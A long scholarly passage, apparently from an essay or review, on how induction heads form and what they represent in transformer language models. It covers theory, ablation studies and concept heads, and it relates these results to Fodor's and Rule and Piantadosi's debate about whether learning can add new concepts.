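A larger network can build the same mechanism in more than one place. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extend the symmetry argument to a class of tasks in which a model predicts the next token from earlier groups of tokens. For a two-layer network with one head per layer, they find 28 directions, three of which make up the induction circuit. Another stores fixed associations, such as "Turing" after "Alan".

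In the experiments, the stored associations formed first, which slowed the formation of the induction circuit. Once a network predicts common pairs from memory, those pairs no longer provide a gradient for induction. If 10% of the tokens are rare ones that the network can't memorise, and 10% of the common tokens have an unusual successor, induction is left with 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, of its former gradient. Repetition in a long context increases the gradient for induction, with a pair that appears twice providing about twice as much as a pair that appears once.

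Musat and colleagues also trained a three-layer network with one head per layer. The two heads of an induction circuit sit in different layers, so the circuit could form in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The researchers varied two of the starting weights and found that the circuit's location depended on them. At some values, a slight change in these weights switched the outcome.

The circuit in layers 2 and 3 won when its own weights started large. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a large weight that belonged to a different circuit, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 won only if one of its own weights and one of a competitor's both started large. Musat and colleagues suggest that the two circuits that use layer 1 help each other because they share a previous-token head, whereas the circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs layer 2 for a different job. A head start for that circuit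 may hold back the one in layers 1 and 3, which gives the one in layers 1 and 2 a chance to win. The paper's plots of individual runs seem to fit this explanation, but it was not tested separately.

The starting weights therefore influence where the mechanism forms. All three circuits compute the same rule, so the result doesn't suggest that a network starts out with some rules and without others. The theorem shows only that weights already lying in the special directions stay there during training, and random starting weights usually lie outside them. In the experiments the weights moved towards those directions, but Musat and colleagues did not prove that they must.

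### A phase transition in the amount of data

Olsson and colleagues meant their comparison with melting ice only as an analogy. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derive a phase transition in the physicist's sense for one half of the induction circuit. They study a single attention head that has to output the token before each position. They call it a copy head, and it corresponds to the circuit's previous-token head.

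Their theory starts from a probability distribution over all possible weights and uses Bayes' rule to work out which attention patterns are most probable after the network has fitted a given number of training sequences. It does not follow a training run. For softmax attention, one number can describe the resulting pattern, because the pattern always lies between even attention to all positions and full attention to the previous one.

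With little data, evenly spread attention is the most probable pattern. As the data increase, a second peak of probability appears near the previous-token pattern, and at about 300 sequences it becomes higher than the first peak. The most probable pattern then jumps from one peak to the other without passing through the patterns between them. Physicists call this a first-order transition, and freezing water is an example.

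To find out whether the softmax causes the jump, Lavie and colleagues also analysed linear attention, which uses the raw scores without a softmax. The network first ignored the context, then attended evenly to all of it, and then shifted gradually towards the previous token. For both kinds of attention, networks that they trained with a standard optimiser behaved as the theory predicted. This is good evidence that the softmax can cause a jump even in a single head that does not depend on any other component.

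This result could be consistent with the smooth curves in the clamping experiments. Those experiments followed one network over time, while Lavie and colleagues compared networks trained on different amounts of data. A network could move smoothly towards a solution that only becomes the best one once there is enough data. The theory covers only one layer, with random tokens and a task that directly rewards copying. They name a two-layer network as the next step, partly because a second layer might change the kind of transition.

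Measurements of larger models suggest that softmax attention does not always produce sharp changes. Xu found that attention sinks formed abruptly in OLMo but gradually in OLMoE, although both were trained on the same data. They also formed gradually in Pythia, which was trained on different data. In the two OLMo models, the sinks took 10 to 20 times as much training text to form as the induction heads did. Xu concludes that sharpness depends on the combination of data and architecture.

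### Formation by chance alignment

In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) proposes that circuits form largely by chance, as crystals do. In a cooling liquid, a crystal starts to grow only when enough molecules happen to line up at once, because smaller clusters fall apart. Physicists call this nucleation. Dong argues that the last missing parts of a circuit must also line up in a single attempt, and that getting all but one right gives no benefit. If each part lines up in one attempt out of ten, three parts line up together about once in 1,000 attempts. If the network could keep each part once it found it, about 30 attempts would be enough.

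Dong tested this on an artificial task in which the answer depends on whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of 1s. Knowing all but one of the chosen bits gives no information about the answer. The waiting time depended on how many parts of the circuit were missing, almost regardless of the circuit's size. For networks that lacked three parts, the median wait was 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 updates when the complete circuit had three, four and five parts, respectively.

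A partly formed induction circuit can reduce the loss, which this task rules out by design. In the simplified transformer, copying reduces the loss before any other part is ready, and matching helps a little before previous-token attention sharpens. Dong's measurements on language models also suggest that partial progress helps, since each extra part lengthened the wait by a factor of only about 1.26. Dong accepts that real models do not form circuits by blind search.

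The theory also assumes that training noise moves the weights around thoroughly enough for the physics of chance escapes to apply, and Dong acknowledges that nobody has proved this for transformers. On another artificial task, Dong found that the networks had learned a shortcut that needed only two parts, and withdrew the claim that the results for larger circuits measured the barrier. The nucleation account is therefore a weak explanation of induction heads. A steady build-up fits the evidence better, including the finding by Aoyama and colleagues that changing the random seed hardly affected when induction heads emerged.

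Dong's measurements of timing are more useful. In five public Pythia models, the best induction head took about 1.24 times as many updates to reach a score of 0.5 as the best previous-token head did. Dong then used this fixed ratio to predict when induction heads would arrive in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. Five of the six had trained on the same data with duplicates removed, so they were not very different from the first group. However, OLMo 1B, a model from another family, had almost exactly the same ratio.

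Dong presents this as a counterexample to Lavie and colleagues, who conclude that a first-order transition gives no warning. Both could be right, because Lavie and colleagues make their claim about the arrival of previous-token attention, which Dong uses as the warning sign for induction.

A more serious conflict is that the simplified transformer develops previous-token attention last, whereas the Pythia models develop it first. A difference of 24% is smaller than the gaps between the available checkpoints (updates 512, 1,000 and 2,000), so the exact ratio depends on interpolation. However, at update 512, when induction was still at baseline in every model, the previous-token score already predicted when induction would arrive, with a median error of about 13%. This supports the order that Dong reports.

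The simplified task probably gives the wrong order for language models because a previous-token head is useful there only for induction. In ordinary text, a model can predict better from the last two tokens than from the last one alone, so a previous-token head can be useful before any induction head exists.

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) analyses a more complete network, with several heads per layer and a feed-forward network, the component that processes each position separately. It proves that training on sequences in which each token depends on several earlier ones produces a generalised induction head, which selects the earlier tokens worth matching. The proof does not cover the standard form of the feed-forward network or models with more layers. None of these theories explains how the circuit forms in a network learning thousands of other regularities from the same text.

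### What a continuous path implies

These models seem at first to support the view that training only uses a fixed capacity. The weights move along a continuous path, and the architecture allowed every point on that path from the start. In the simplified transformer, the path stays in the space spanned by 19 directions that the researchers could write down before training.

But the researchers could write down these directions only because they knew the data as well as the architecture. One of the three directions that matter contains the rule $M$, which connects an item's position to its label's. The experimenters chose this rule, and the initial weights contain no information about it. With a different rule, training would presumably have moved the weights in a different direction. Like the whole space of weights in Smolensky's objection to Fodor, these directions describe weights the network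 could reach and are not hypotheses that it holds.

Even if some setting of a network's weights implements a rule, training may not reach it. Dong trained small language models on ordinary text and then added passages of repeated tokens. When the passages came immediately, the models learned induction after about 500 updates. When they came after 3,600 updates of ordinary text, models with the same architecture did not learn it in 4,400 further updates. Resetting the query and key weights to random values restored the ability to learn induction in all six runs, but resetting the value weights never did. A much higher share of repeated text could also restore the ability. These models were unusual in that, unlike the original Pythia models, they did not form induction heads from ordinary text alone. Still, the result shows that a network can become unable to learn a rule that its architecture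 can express, at least from the same data.

A continuous path also doesn't determine when the network gains the new capacity. At time 5 in the product model, each part works at 20% of full strength, but the whole circuit works at 0.8%. Each part's growth depends on the current size of the other two, so the parts already affect one another, but together they have almost no effect on predictions. If having a capacity means being able to do the task, the network gains it between about time 8 and time 9.5. If a very weak version of the circuit is enough, the network had the capacity from the beginning, but so would almost any network with random weights.

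The order in which the heads form matters more for the dispute with Fodor. If previous-token heads form first in language models and already serve other purposes, then the induction head puts an existing representation to new use, which Fodor accepted was possible. That would leave open how the previous-token code itself arose. In the theory of Lavie and colleagues, the most probable network's output carries information about which token came before which only above the threshold, because below it the network attends evenly to every position.

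The theory is also the closest of these models to Fodor's picture of learning. Every candidate pattern has a probability before any data arrive, as the possible meanings of "dax" do, and the previous-token pattern is one of the candidates. But the list of candidates exists only in the researchers' calculation. An individual network has just one set of weights and one attention pattern for each text, and it does not compare that pattern with the alternatives.

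## What the architecture can compute before any training

Training can only teach a network functions that some setting of its weights computes. For induction, which functions are available depends mostly on the number of layers, and part of that dependence has been proved mathematically.

### Why one layer is not enough

No head in an ordinary one-layer transformer can be an induction head, however long the model trains. Olsson and colleagues explain why in a footnote. An induction head attends to a token because the token before it matches the current one, so its score for a position has to depend on the token before that position. A head in the first layer computes each score from only the current token, the token at the position being scored, and their places in the text.

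In the text A B C D A, the head should attend from the last A to B, which followed the earlier A. In C B A D A, it should attend to D for the same reason. But both texts have B in second place, D in fourth place and A at the end, so the head gives B the same score in both, and D too. It therefore cannot prefer B to D in the first text and D to B in the second.

The heads of a one-layer network can find the answer together by some less direct route only if the network is large, as Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Their proof uses a problem from communication complexity in which Alice has a string of $k$ bits and Bob wants to know the bit at one position. Alice doesn't know which position, and she may send only one message, so she has to send at least $k$ bits. If she sent fewer, two different strings would share a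 message, and Bob would get a wrong answer for one of them when he wanted a bit at which they differ.

Sanford and colleagues put Alice's bits and Bob's choice of bit into a single text. Alice's bits occupy every second position. Each has a 0 before it, except the bit Bob wants, which has a "?" before it. The text ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the text is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The correct prediction is the token that followed the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob wants.

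In a one-layer network, each head's output at the final "?" is an average of contributions from single tokens. Alice can therefore work out the contribution of her own tokens without knowing where the earlier "?" stands, send Bob the result, and leave him to add the rest. If the network always predicted correctly, this would solve the puzzle, so her message must contain at least $k$ bits. Its length is proportional to the number of heads $h$, times the number of entries $m$ in each vector, times the bits of precision $p$ in each entry. For a text of $n$ tokens, this gives

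$$h \, m \, p \ge c \, n$$

for some constant $c$. The argument fails for two layers, because the first layer can combine Alice's tokens with Bob's before the second layer computes any scores. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed length and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

Aoyama and colleagues summarise the result as showing that induction needs two layers unless the vectors become exponentially longer. "Exponentially" here compares $n$ with $\log n$, and the requirement is modest for real models. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer, 768 entries per vector and texts of up to 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits per entry, the product of heads, entries and bits is about 147,000, whereas the proof, which uses three symbols, requires at most about 4,000. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why their one-layer models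 failed to learn induction, though the footnote explains why no single head could do it.

A large enough one-layer network could avoid the limit by copying the whole text into one vector, with a separate slot for each position, and then searching that vector. The theorem allows this because it does not restrict the final step that turns the vector into a prediction. Such a network would compute the right function without an induction head.

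Extra width helps less without a powerful final step. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves lower bounds on the number of heads that one-layer, attention-only networks need, and these bounds hold for vectors of any length and precision. They extend to "multi-hop" induction, in which the network looks up what followed A, then what followed that token, and so on. *Indexing* (2026), a review of this area, reports a one-layer result for ordinary induction that also holds at infinite precision. It lists the corresponding question for transformers with several layers as open.

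### Two layers with one head each

Several groups have written down two-layer networks that perform induction. *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) proves that one head per layer is enough, without feed-forward networks. The network's residual stream is twice as long as a token's code, so it can hold both the current token and the previous one.

The first head scores positions only by their distance, and its attention falls off at a rate $p$ that training can set. In a long text, it puts a fraction $1 - e^{-p}$ of its attention on the previous token, which is 63% for $p = 1$, 95% for $p = 3$ and 99% for $p = 5$. The second head uses only the content of the vectors. The error of the whole circuit shrinks in proportion to $e^{-p}$ and doesn't grow with the length of the text.

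The two proofs define the task slightly differently. Sanford and colleagues ask for the token that followed the most recent occurrence, while Wang and colleagues spread attention over every earlier occurrence, as induction heads in trained models do.

Some texts require matching more than one token. After C A B, D A E and then C A, matching only A finds both B and E as possible next tokens, while matching the pair C A finds only B. Earlier constructions for matching $k$ tokens used either a third layer or a number of heads that grew with $k$. Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, proved that two layers with one head each can match any number of tokens.

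With two tokens, the first head blends the two preceding tokens at every position in the ratio 3 to 9, with the older token getting the larger share. The last position also needs a blend of the current token and the one before it, in the ratio 1 to 3, for the second head to compare with the first blends. Previous designs used another head or layer to make this second blend. Ekbote and colleagues instead use the feed-forward network between the layers, which removes the older token from the first blend and adds the current one. The network can identify the older token because its weight is larger than all the other weights combined, however many tokens the blend contains. The second head then attends wherever the first blend points in the same direction as the last position's second blend, which happens only when every token matches.

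The construction needs vectors with $6S + 3$ entries for a vocabulary of $S$ tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 would require 300,003 entries and more than 800 billion weights, far more than the small models that learn ordinary induction have. These sizes are upper limits on what is needed, since a more efficient construction might need less.

A proof that some setting of the weights works doesn't show that training will find it. When Ekbote and colleagues trained a network of this kind on Markov chains in which each token depended on the three before it, the first head's attention covered those three positions and increased with distance, as in the construction. Their proof about training covers only matches on a single token. It also assumes that training changes only the first head's attention to position and then the strength of the second head's matching, with the remaining parts already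 set to work well.

### Changing the architecture by one number per head

Olsson and colleagues tested the role of depth by giving one-layer models what they lacked. Normally a head's key at position $j$ comes from that position alone. In their "smeared key" models, it is a mixture of the keys at $j$ and at the position before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

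Each head has a number $\alpha$, which gradient descent adjusts along with the weights, and the function $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 1, the head is ordinary. When it is 0, every key comes from the previous token, and a single head can do what the whole induction circuit does.

Take a start marker followed by A B C A, with the same codes as in the earlier four-token example and a query of 6 times the code for A. The mixture determines how much attention B receives:

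| Share of the key from the position itself | Attention on B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 25% | 89% |
| 0% | 99% |

Olsson and colleagues predicted that one-layer models with smeared keys would go through the phase change. These models did, and their in-context learning rose sharply, which never happened in ordinary one-layer models. Two-layer models with smeared keys improved earlier than ordinary two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues extend this result to larger models, but the experiment they describe covers only one and two layers, so it provides no evidence about deeper networks.

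The experiment is better evidence than the matching timing in ordinary training runs, because Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture while keeping the proportions and the training the same. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and warn that bigger models may also use other mechanisms. The evidence is also limited because smeared keys let a head's attention depend on the previous token for any purpose, so a model could use them for something other than induction.

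The change made a new kind of head possible in one-layer models. Two-layer models could already express induction, so the change only gave them a shorter route to it, much as supplying a ready-made first layer did in the clamping experiments.

### Growing a layer

The one-layer case closely parallels Fodor's argument that learning cannot add primitive concepts. More data can't help a one-layer head, just as it can't help the dax learner who lacks the concept HEAVY. Adding a second layer can help, and the closest equivalent in a child is maturation. According to Rule and Piantadosi, Fodor accepted in 1975 that growth in memory or processing speed might let a mind express new concepts, but he thought learning was unlikely to cause such growth.

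Adding a second layer to a one-layer model expands the range of functions its architecture can express to include induction, but the network still has to learn it. Suppose an engineer adds the layer to a trained model and sets the layer's output weights to zero. The layer then contributes nothing, so the network's predictions and representations stay the same. If the network later learns induction, its predictions and representations change, but the range of functions the architecture can express does not.

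Adding an untrained layer made induction possible, and training produced it. If a capacity were whatever the architecture can express, the network would have gained induction when the layer was added, which seems wrong to me. Fodor's argument, applied to weights, covers only the first step, in which induction became possible.

Smeared keys also show that the range of functions an architecture can compute depends on what researchers count as part of it. An ordinary one-layer head is a smeared-key head with $\sigma(\alpha)$ fixed at 1. Changing $\alpha$ takes the model beyond the ordinary head's limit. Researchers must make that change themselves if they treat $\alpha$ as part of the design, but training makes it if they let gradient descent adjust $\alpha$.

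### A fixed range is true of every learner

Smolensky's objection to Fodor also applies to the argument from range. Every finite learner has a fixed set of reachable states, so having one doesn't by itself show that a learner acquired nothing new. Turing answered his own puzzle about learning machines by saying that the rules changed by learning are of a "less pretentious kind", with only temporary validity. The machine learns these temporary rules, while its fixed rules determine how it changes.

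Susan Carey makes a similar complaint about the idea that people possess every concept they could ever acquire. On that definition, possession is "unproblematic, but empty", because even the firmest opponent of innate concepts would agree that people have the potential for the concepts they later acquire. Rule and Piantadosi recommend the philosopher David Chalmers's test for merely verbal disputes, which is to ban the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains.

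Without the word "capacity", both sides can agree about which weights compute induction. They can still disagree about whether the trained network represents something new and whether it got there by learning. Facts about which functions an architecture can compute don't settle either question, but they are informative when they show that one learner can't do something another can, as the one-layer results do.

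### Minds with no expressive power left to gain

Among their replies to Fodor, Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are Turing-universal, meaning they can carry out any computation that any machine can. Turing designed his abstract machine as a model of a person calculating with pencil and paper. People also learn and reason about universal systems such as Rule 110, which updates a row of black and white squares. If concepts are computations, a universal mind can already express all of them, so learning a concept can't increase its expressive power.

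This reply doesn't apply to a small transformer. The one-layer results prove that some computations are beyond such a network, and adding a layer makes some of them possible, so it makes sense to ask whether its expressive power has grown. The answer changes if the network can write down intermediate steps and read them back, which is something like having the pencil and paper. *Indexing* describes a proof that a one-layer transformer of any size needs exactly $k$ such steps to apply $k$ functions in a row, although the proof assumes that each head attends to only one position.

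Rule and Piantadosi's reply to Fodor is easier to apply to a two-layer network. The network could express induction before training, so what it gained must be something other than a wider expressive range. But Fodor could accept that, and Rule and Piantadosi acknowledge that their point refutes none of his particular premises. It challenges his assumption that acquiring a concept would have to extend what the mind can express, without explaining what acquiring a concept is.

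In a related reply, Rule and Piantadosi argue that a concept with no simpler concepts as parts must still be made of simpler computations, just as a letter in a computer is made of bits, not smaller letters. The code for "preceded by A" fits this account, since it comes from attending one position back and copying a vector, and neither operation looks like a concept. If such parts are enough, the network didn't need a concept of "preceded by" to build the code. Fodor would answer that a vector built this way is not yet a concept, whatever its parts.

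### Limits of memory and time

Actual minds have limited memory and time, and Rule and Piantadosi argue that under such limits learning does extend what a mind can express. They imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols, so it cannot express a concept that takes six primitives. If it names two chunks of three primitives each, it can express the same concept with two symbols. Fodor conceded something similar about learning a natural language, but he considered practical limits theoretically uninteresting and framed his argument for minds with unlimited resources.

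The one-layer theorem makes that position awkward for anyone who uses transformers to support Fodor. The theorem is about limited resources, since it compares the size of the network with the length of the text. In the setting that Sanford and colleagues study, a one-layer network of unlimited size can solve the task, so ignoring resources would remove the difference between one layer and two. A Fodorian who cites the one-layer limit as a case of fixed expressive power is relying on resource limits, and so can't dismiss them when Rule and Piantadosi appeal to them.

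The induction circuit also contains something like a chunk. The previous-token head combines a token's identity with its position relative to the next token, and stores the result where a later head can read it in one step. Until the first layer passes on usable information about order, the heads in the second layer are as limited as those of a one-layer model. Training the first layer then extends what the second can express, even though the set of functions the whole network can express hasn't changed.

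The comparison is weak at one point, because Rule and Piantadosi need chunking to have a definite beginning and end so that they can compare the possibilities before and after it. The previous-token code grows gradually, and random weights already give the second layer a faint trace of it. The set of everything the mind could reach by forming chunks was also fixed from the start, so the gain exists only relative to what the learner has built so far. I think this is the comparison that matters for explaining behaviour, because a head can use only the codes that are present when it runs.

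### Possession in degrees

Fodor's arguments treat possession as all or nothing, and Rule and Piantadosi propose to measure it. Let $T(c)$ be the number of bits needed to specify a concept $c$, and $R(c)$ the number that the learner still has to extract from its surroundings in order to represent it. Then

$$\text{degree of possession of } c = T(c) - R(c)$$

Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits. A program with only a keyboard has to get nearly all of those bits from the typist. A program with an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters needs only 57 bits, to specify the order in which to press them. One with a button for each of the roughly 4,850 sentences needs about 52,400 bits, so it already contains about 91% of the text. (They give 36,316 bits and 94%, but 36,316 is the same quantity in nats.) All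 these programs can produce any text, but they differ in how much of this book they already contain.

On this measure, what Fodor called belief fixation is a way of acquiring a concept. In the dax example, the learner's probability for SMALL OR RED went from 20% to 40% to 100%. Picking out a hypothesis with probability $P$ takes $\log_2(1/P)$ bits, so the number of bits needed fell from 2.3 to 1.3 and then to 0. Rule and Piantadosi count each drop as partly acquiring the concept. A Fodorian would say that the learner already had the concept and that it only became easier for her to select.

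The measure fits several facts about induction well. A one-layer model too small to compute the rule can't learn it from any amount of text, so $R$ is infinite. Rule and Piantadosi call such a concept "anti-possessed". In a two-layer model, $R$ is finite and shrinks as the circuit develops, including during the plateau when the loss hardly changes. The measure also allows for cases where learning makes a rule harder to acquire. Dong's small models, which could no longer learn induction after thousands of updates on ordinary text, would be an example.

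Putting numbers on it is much harder. The amount of training text is a poor substitute for $R$. In the experiments of Aoyama and colleagues, models trained with large batches needed far more text to form induction heads than models trained with small ones, though the networks did not differ at the start. Rule and Piantadosi say that $R$ counts only what the learner extracts, which excludes the text that large batches waste, but they give no way of measuring extraction in a network. $T$ is also uncertain, because its value depends on the language used to describe the concept and can differ by a constant number of bits between two languages. That constant may not matter for a whole novel, but for a rule as short as induction it could be larger than $T$ itself.

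As a cruder comparison, researchers could take checkpoints from before the phase change, continue training each on the same text with the same settings, and record how much more training each needs to form induction heads. If later checkpoints need much less, the earlier training has supplied part of the rule. The results would only rank the checkpoints, and some of the difference between them might come from general improvements, such as better codes for the tokens, that help with many rules besides induction.

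## What the finished circuit represents

Most of what a trained induction circuit does is matching and copying, which are operations and don't represent anything. The only candidate for a new representation is the code at B that means "preceded by A", which the first head passes to the second. The circuit may therefore have given the network something new to represent, or only a new way of processing what it already represented.

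### The same numbers in a new place

The toy codes from the four-token example show why both descriptions are tempting. Give each position six entries, three for its own token and three that the previous-token head can write to. After the first layer, the second position of two short texts holds these values:

| Text | Own token | Previous token |
|---|---|---|
| A B | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

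One could argue that the circuit adds only an operation, because (1, 0, 0) is the code for A, which was in the network before any head ran. The previous-token head moved that code one position to the right and into a different part of the vector. On this reading, training taught the network where to put codes it already had.

On the other reading, it matters where the head writes. If it wrote into the same three entries as the token's own code, both texts would give (1, 1, 0), and the vector would not show which token came first. With a separate part, the two vectors differ, and the difference corresponds to the order of the tokens, which no single token code expresses. Olsson and colleagues note that in trained models this separate information determines where an induction head attends, and that the attended token's own identity has little effect on this.

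In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner list three conditions that mainstream theories set for a system's activity to represent a feature. The activity must carry information about the feature, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be able to misrepresent the feature. To illustrate why carrying information isn't enough, they describe throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent it.

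Unlike the ripples, the code for the previous token meets all three conditions for being a representation. It carries the information, the induction head uses it, and it can be wrong. Suppose we exchange the previous-token parts at B and C in the sequence A B C A. The vector at C now contains "preceded by A", which is false. In the toy circuit, the induction head would put 99% of its attention on C and predict C, as we would expect if A had really come before C. The code is a representation even though the network assembled it from a token code it already had.

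The alternative mechanism in GPT-2 is a reason for caution about larger models. Its first head passes on the position of the earlier A, so no part of the circuit needs to represent "preceded by A". Both circuits predict B, and both would score well on the standard test. A high prefix-matching score is therefore good evidence that a circuit performs the operation, but it doesn't show what the circuit represents.

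### Switching heads off

The most direct way to find out whether a trained model uses a head is to run the model without it. Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times, using 10,000 examples for each head at each checkpoint. In small models built only from attention layers, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change until the end of training. In small models that also had feed-forward networks, the heads clearly contributed, but Olsson and colleagues call the evidence that they were the main source only suggestive.

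"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its largest models. The computation needed for a full set grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 1.33, so a model with 1,000 times as many parameters needs about 10,000 times as much. For those models, the paper relies on correlation and on analogy with the small ones.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) repeats the test on eight small open models. The best induction head in each had a prefix-matching score between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Removing that head damaged the models' ability to complete a copied sequence, relative to removing 24 random heads. But removing the feed-forward network in the same layer did as much damage or more. In the smallest Pythia model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the feed-forward network and by 1.41 without the head. The study concludes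 only that induction circuits contribute to the behaviour, not that attention matters more than the rest of the layer. That seems right, since a feed-forward network does much besides induction and removing it disrupts all of that too.

Ablations do little to show whether the previous-token head supplies new content or merely moves existing content to a useful place, because removing the head would break induction in either case. To learn what a head's output represents, researchers have to change the output or vary the head's input.

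### Heads that translate and match patterns

Olsson and colleagues looked for heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that copy random text, as the definition of an induction head requires, and also do something more abstract. The copying score in the table measures how much a head raises the probability of the tokens it attends to.

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
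| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

When the model read the same passage in English, French and German, the translation head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word in the current one. Its attention pattern deviated slightly from a straight line because the three languages order their words differently. The head often failed to raise the probability of the right word directly, which fits its low copying score. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers do the remaining processing.

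The test of the pattern-matching head used lines of text generated from four templates, with each line ending in a number that identified its template. At the end of "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line with "April fish" and largely ignored "grey bird", which shares a word but belongs to another template. Over a range of such problems, it put about 65% of its attention on lines from the same template, compared with roughly 25% if it had attended evenly to all earlier lines.

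One explanation is that the heads run a general procedure of which literal copying is a special case, much as copying English text could be described as translating English into English. Another is that a head copies literally when it reads the plain token codes and behaves more abstractly when it reads the codes that earlier layers compute from them. If those layers give "cat" and "chat" similar codes, a head that matches codes will match across languages with no change to its own weights. On the second explanation, the induction head only matches and copies, and the abstraction comes from the earlier layers. The researchers went looking for these few examples and present them as evidence of plausibility. They could not trace the mechanism in a model of that size.

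### Tokens and concepts

Later experiments suggest that large models divide this work among different heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They distinguished token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words.

To find the concept heads, the researchers used words that split into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The model read some random tokens followed by the word, then the same random tokens again, so that "w" should come next. The researchers took each head's output at that point, inserted it into a run where the first half of the text had been different, and measured how much it raised the probability of "ax", the token after next. A head that promotes "ax" before the model has produced "w"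 is probably carrying information about the whole word. To find token heads, they used random tokens throughout and measured the effect on the next token.

The two rankings had little overlap. The heads also attended to different places. With "windowpane" next in line, token heads attended to "window" and concept heads to "ane", the end of the word, where earlier studies had found that models store information about a word as a whole. Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a list of ten words to copy, translate or otherwise transform, and switched off one kind of head at a time. In Llama-2-7b the results were these:

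| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Largely unaffected |
| Copying English words | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Largely unaffected | Accuracy falls |

A model can still copy English words after losing either type of head, because it can copy them by spelling or by meaning. When the researchers removed 32 token heads from Llama-2-7b and asked it to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased. Llama-3-8b, asked to repeat a short Python loop, wrote an equivalent one-line expression. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a patient with a brain injury may read CANARY aloud as "parrot". Two other models gave similar results, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia, and the separation between the two types of head was weaker for single-token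 words.

Researchers also tested what the concept heads carry. They took the heads' outputs while the model translated a word such as "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". The inserted outputs changed the meaning but not the output language, which is hard to explain if the heads were moving spellings. This is much better evidence of what the heads carry than an ablation gives.

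Concept heads don't necessarily create the content they copy. They read the ends of words, where earlier layers have already combined the tokens, and carry the result to where the model uses it. They copy the meaning of "child" as an ordinary induction head copies the identity of B. In both cases, the step that might add new content comes earlier, when one component gathers information from several positions into a form that another can read.

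### Rules over arbitrary tokens

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for even more abstract contents. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a rule and an incomplete third. Under the rule ABA, the examples might be "cup tree cup" and "sky pen sky", and after "dog lamp" the model should answer "dog". Under ABB, it should answer "lamp". The researchers drew the tokens at random, so associations between words could not help, and the model got 95% right.

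"Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models" proposes that three groups of attention heads work in sequence. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers detect which tokens in an example are the same and mark the last one as filling the "A" or "B" role. Symbolic induction heads in middle layers use these marks to predict which role comes next. Retrieval heads in later layers look up the token that fills that role in the current example.

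To test the first two stages, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which the same token, in the same position, was the A in one and the B in the other. They then copied a head's output from one prompt into the other. If the output encoded the token's role, the model's answer should shift towards the other role's token, and this happened for a small set of heads. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas removing the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers did not do so until almost none were left.

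"The A of this example" is a richer candidate for new content than "preceded by A". It applies equally to "cup" and "sky", and it isn't the code of any token. But the heads that use it are not the induction heads that form in the phase change. Across the model, the score for symbolic induction had a correlation of only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score. The two kinds of head run a similar procedure on different material. Olsson and colleagues guessed that the same head does both, but this seems not to hold for this task in this model. Yang and colleagues also found that the outputs of the symbolic heads kept some information about the particular tokens, so the roles they carry are not perfectly abstract.

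### Which heads drive in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this against an alternative explanation, function-vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

A function vector is a compact representation of a task. To find the heads that carry one, researchers average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then shuffle the example answers in other prompts, so the examples no longer show the task, and replace the head's output with this average as the model processes them. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task.

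Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of the top induction heads or the top function-vector heads with their averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, which seemed to support the older view. But the two kinds are hard to separate, because a typical function-vector head scores higher on induction than 90 to 95% of all heads, even though few heads are in the top 2% on both measures and in seven of the models none are. So they repeated the test without removing any head in the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy severely, and more so in larger models.

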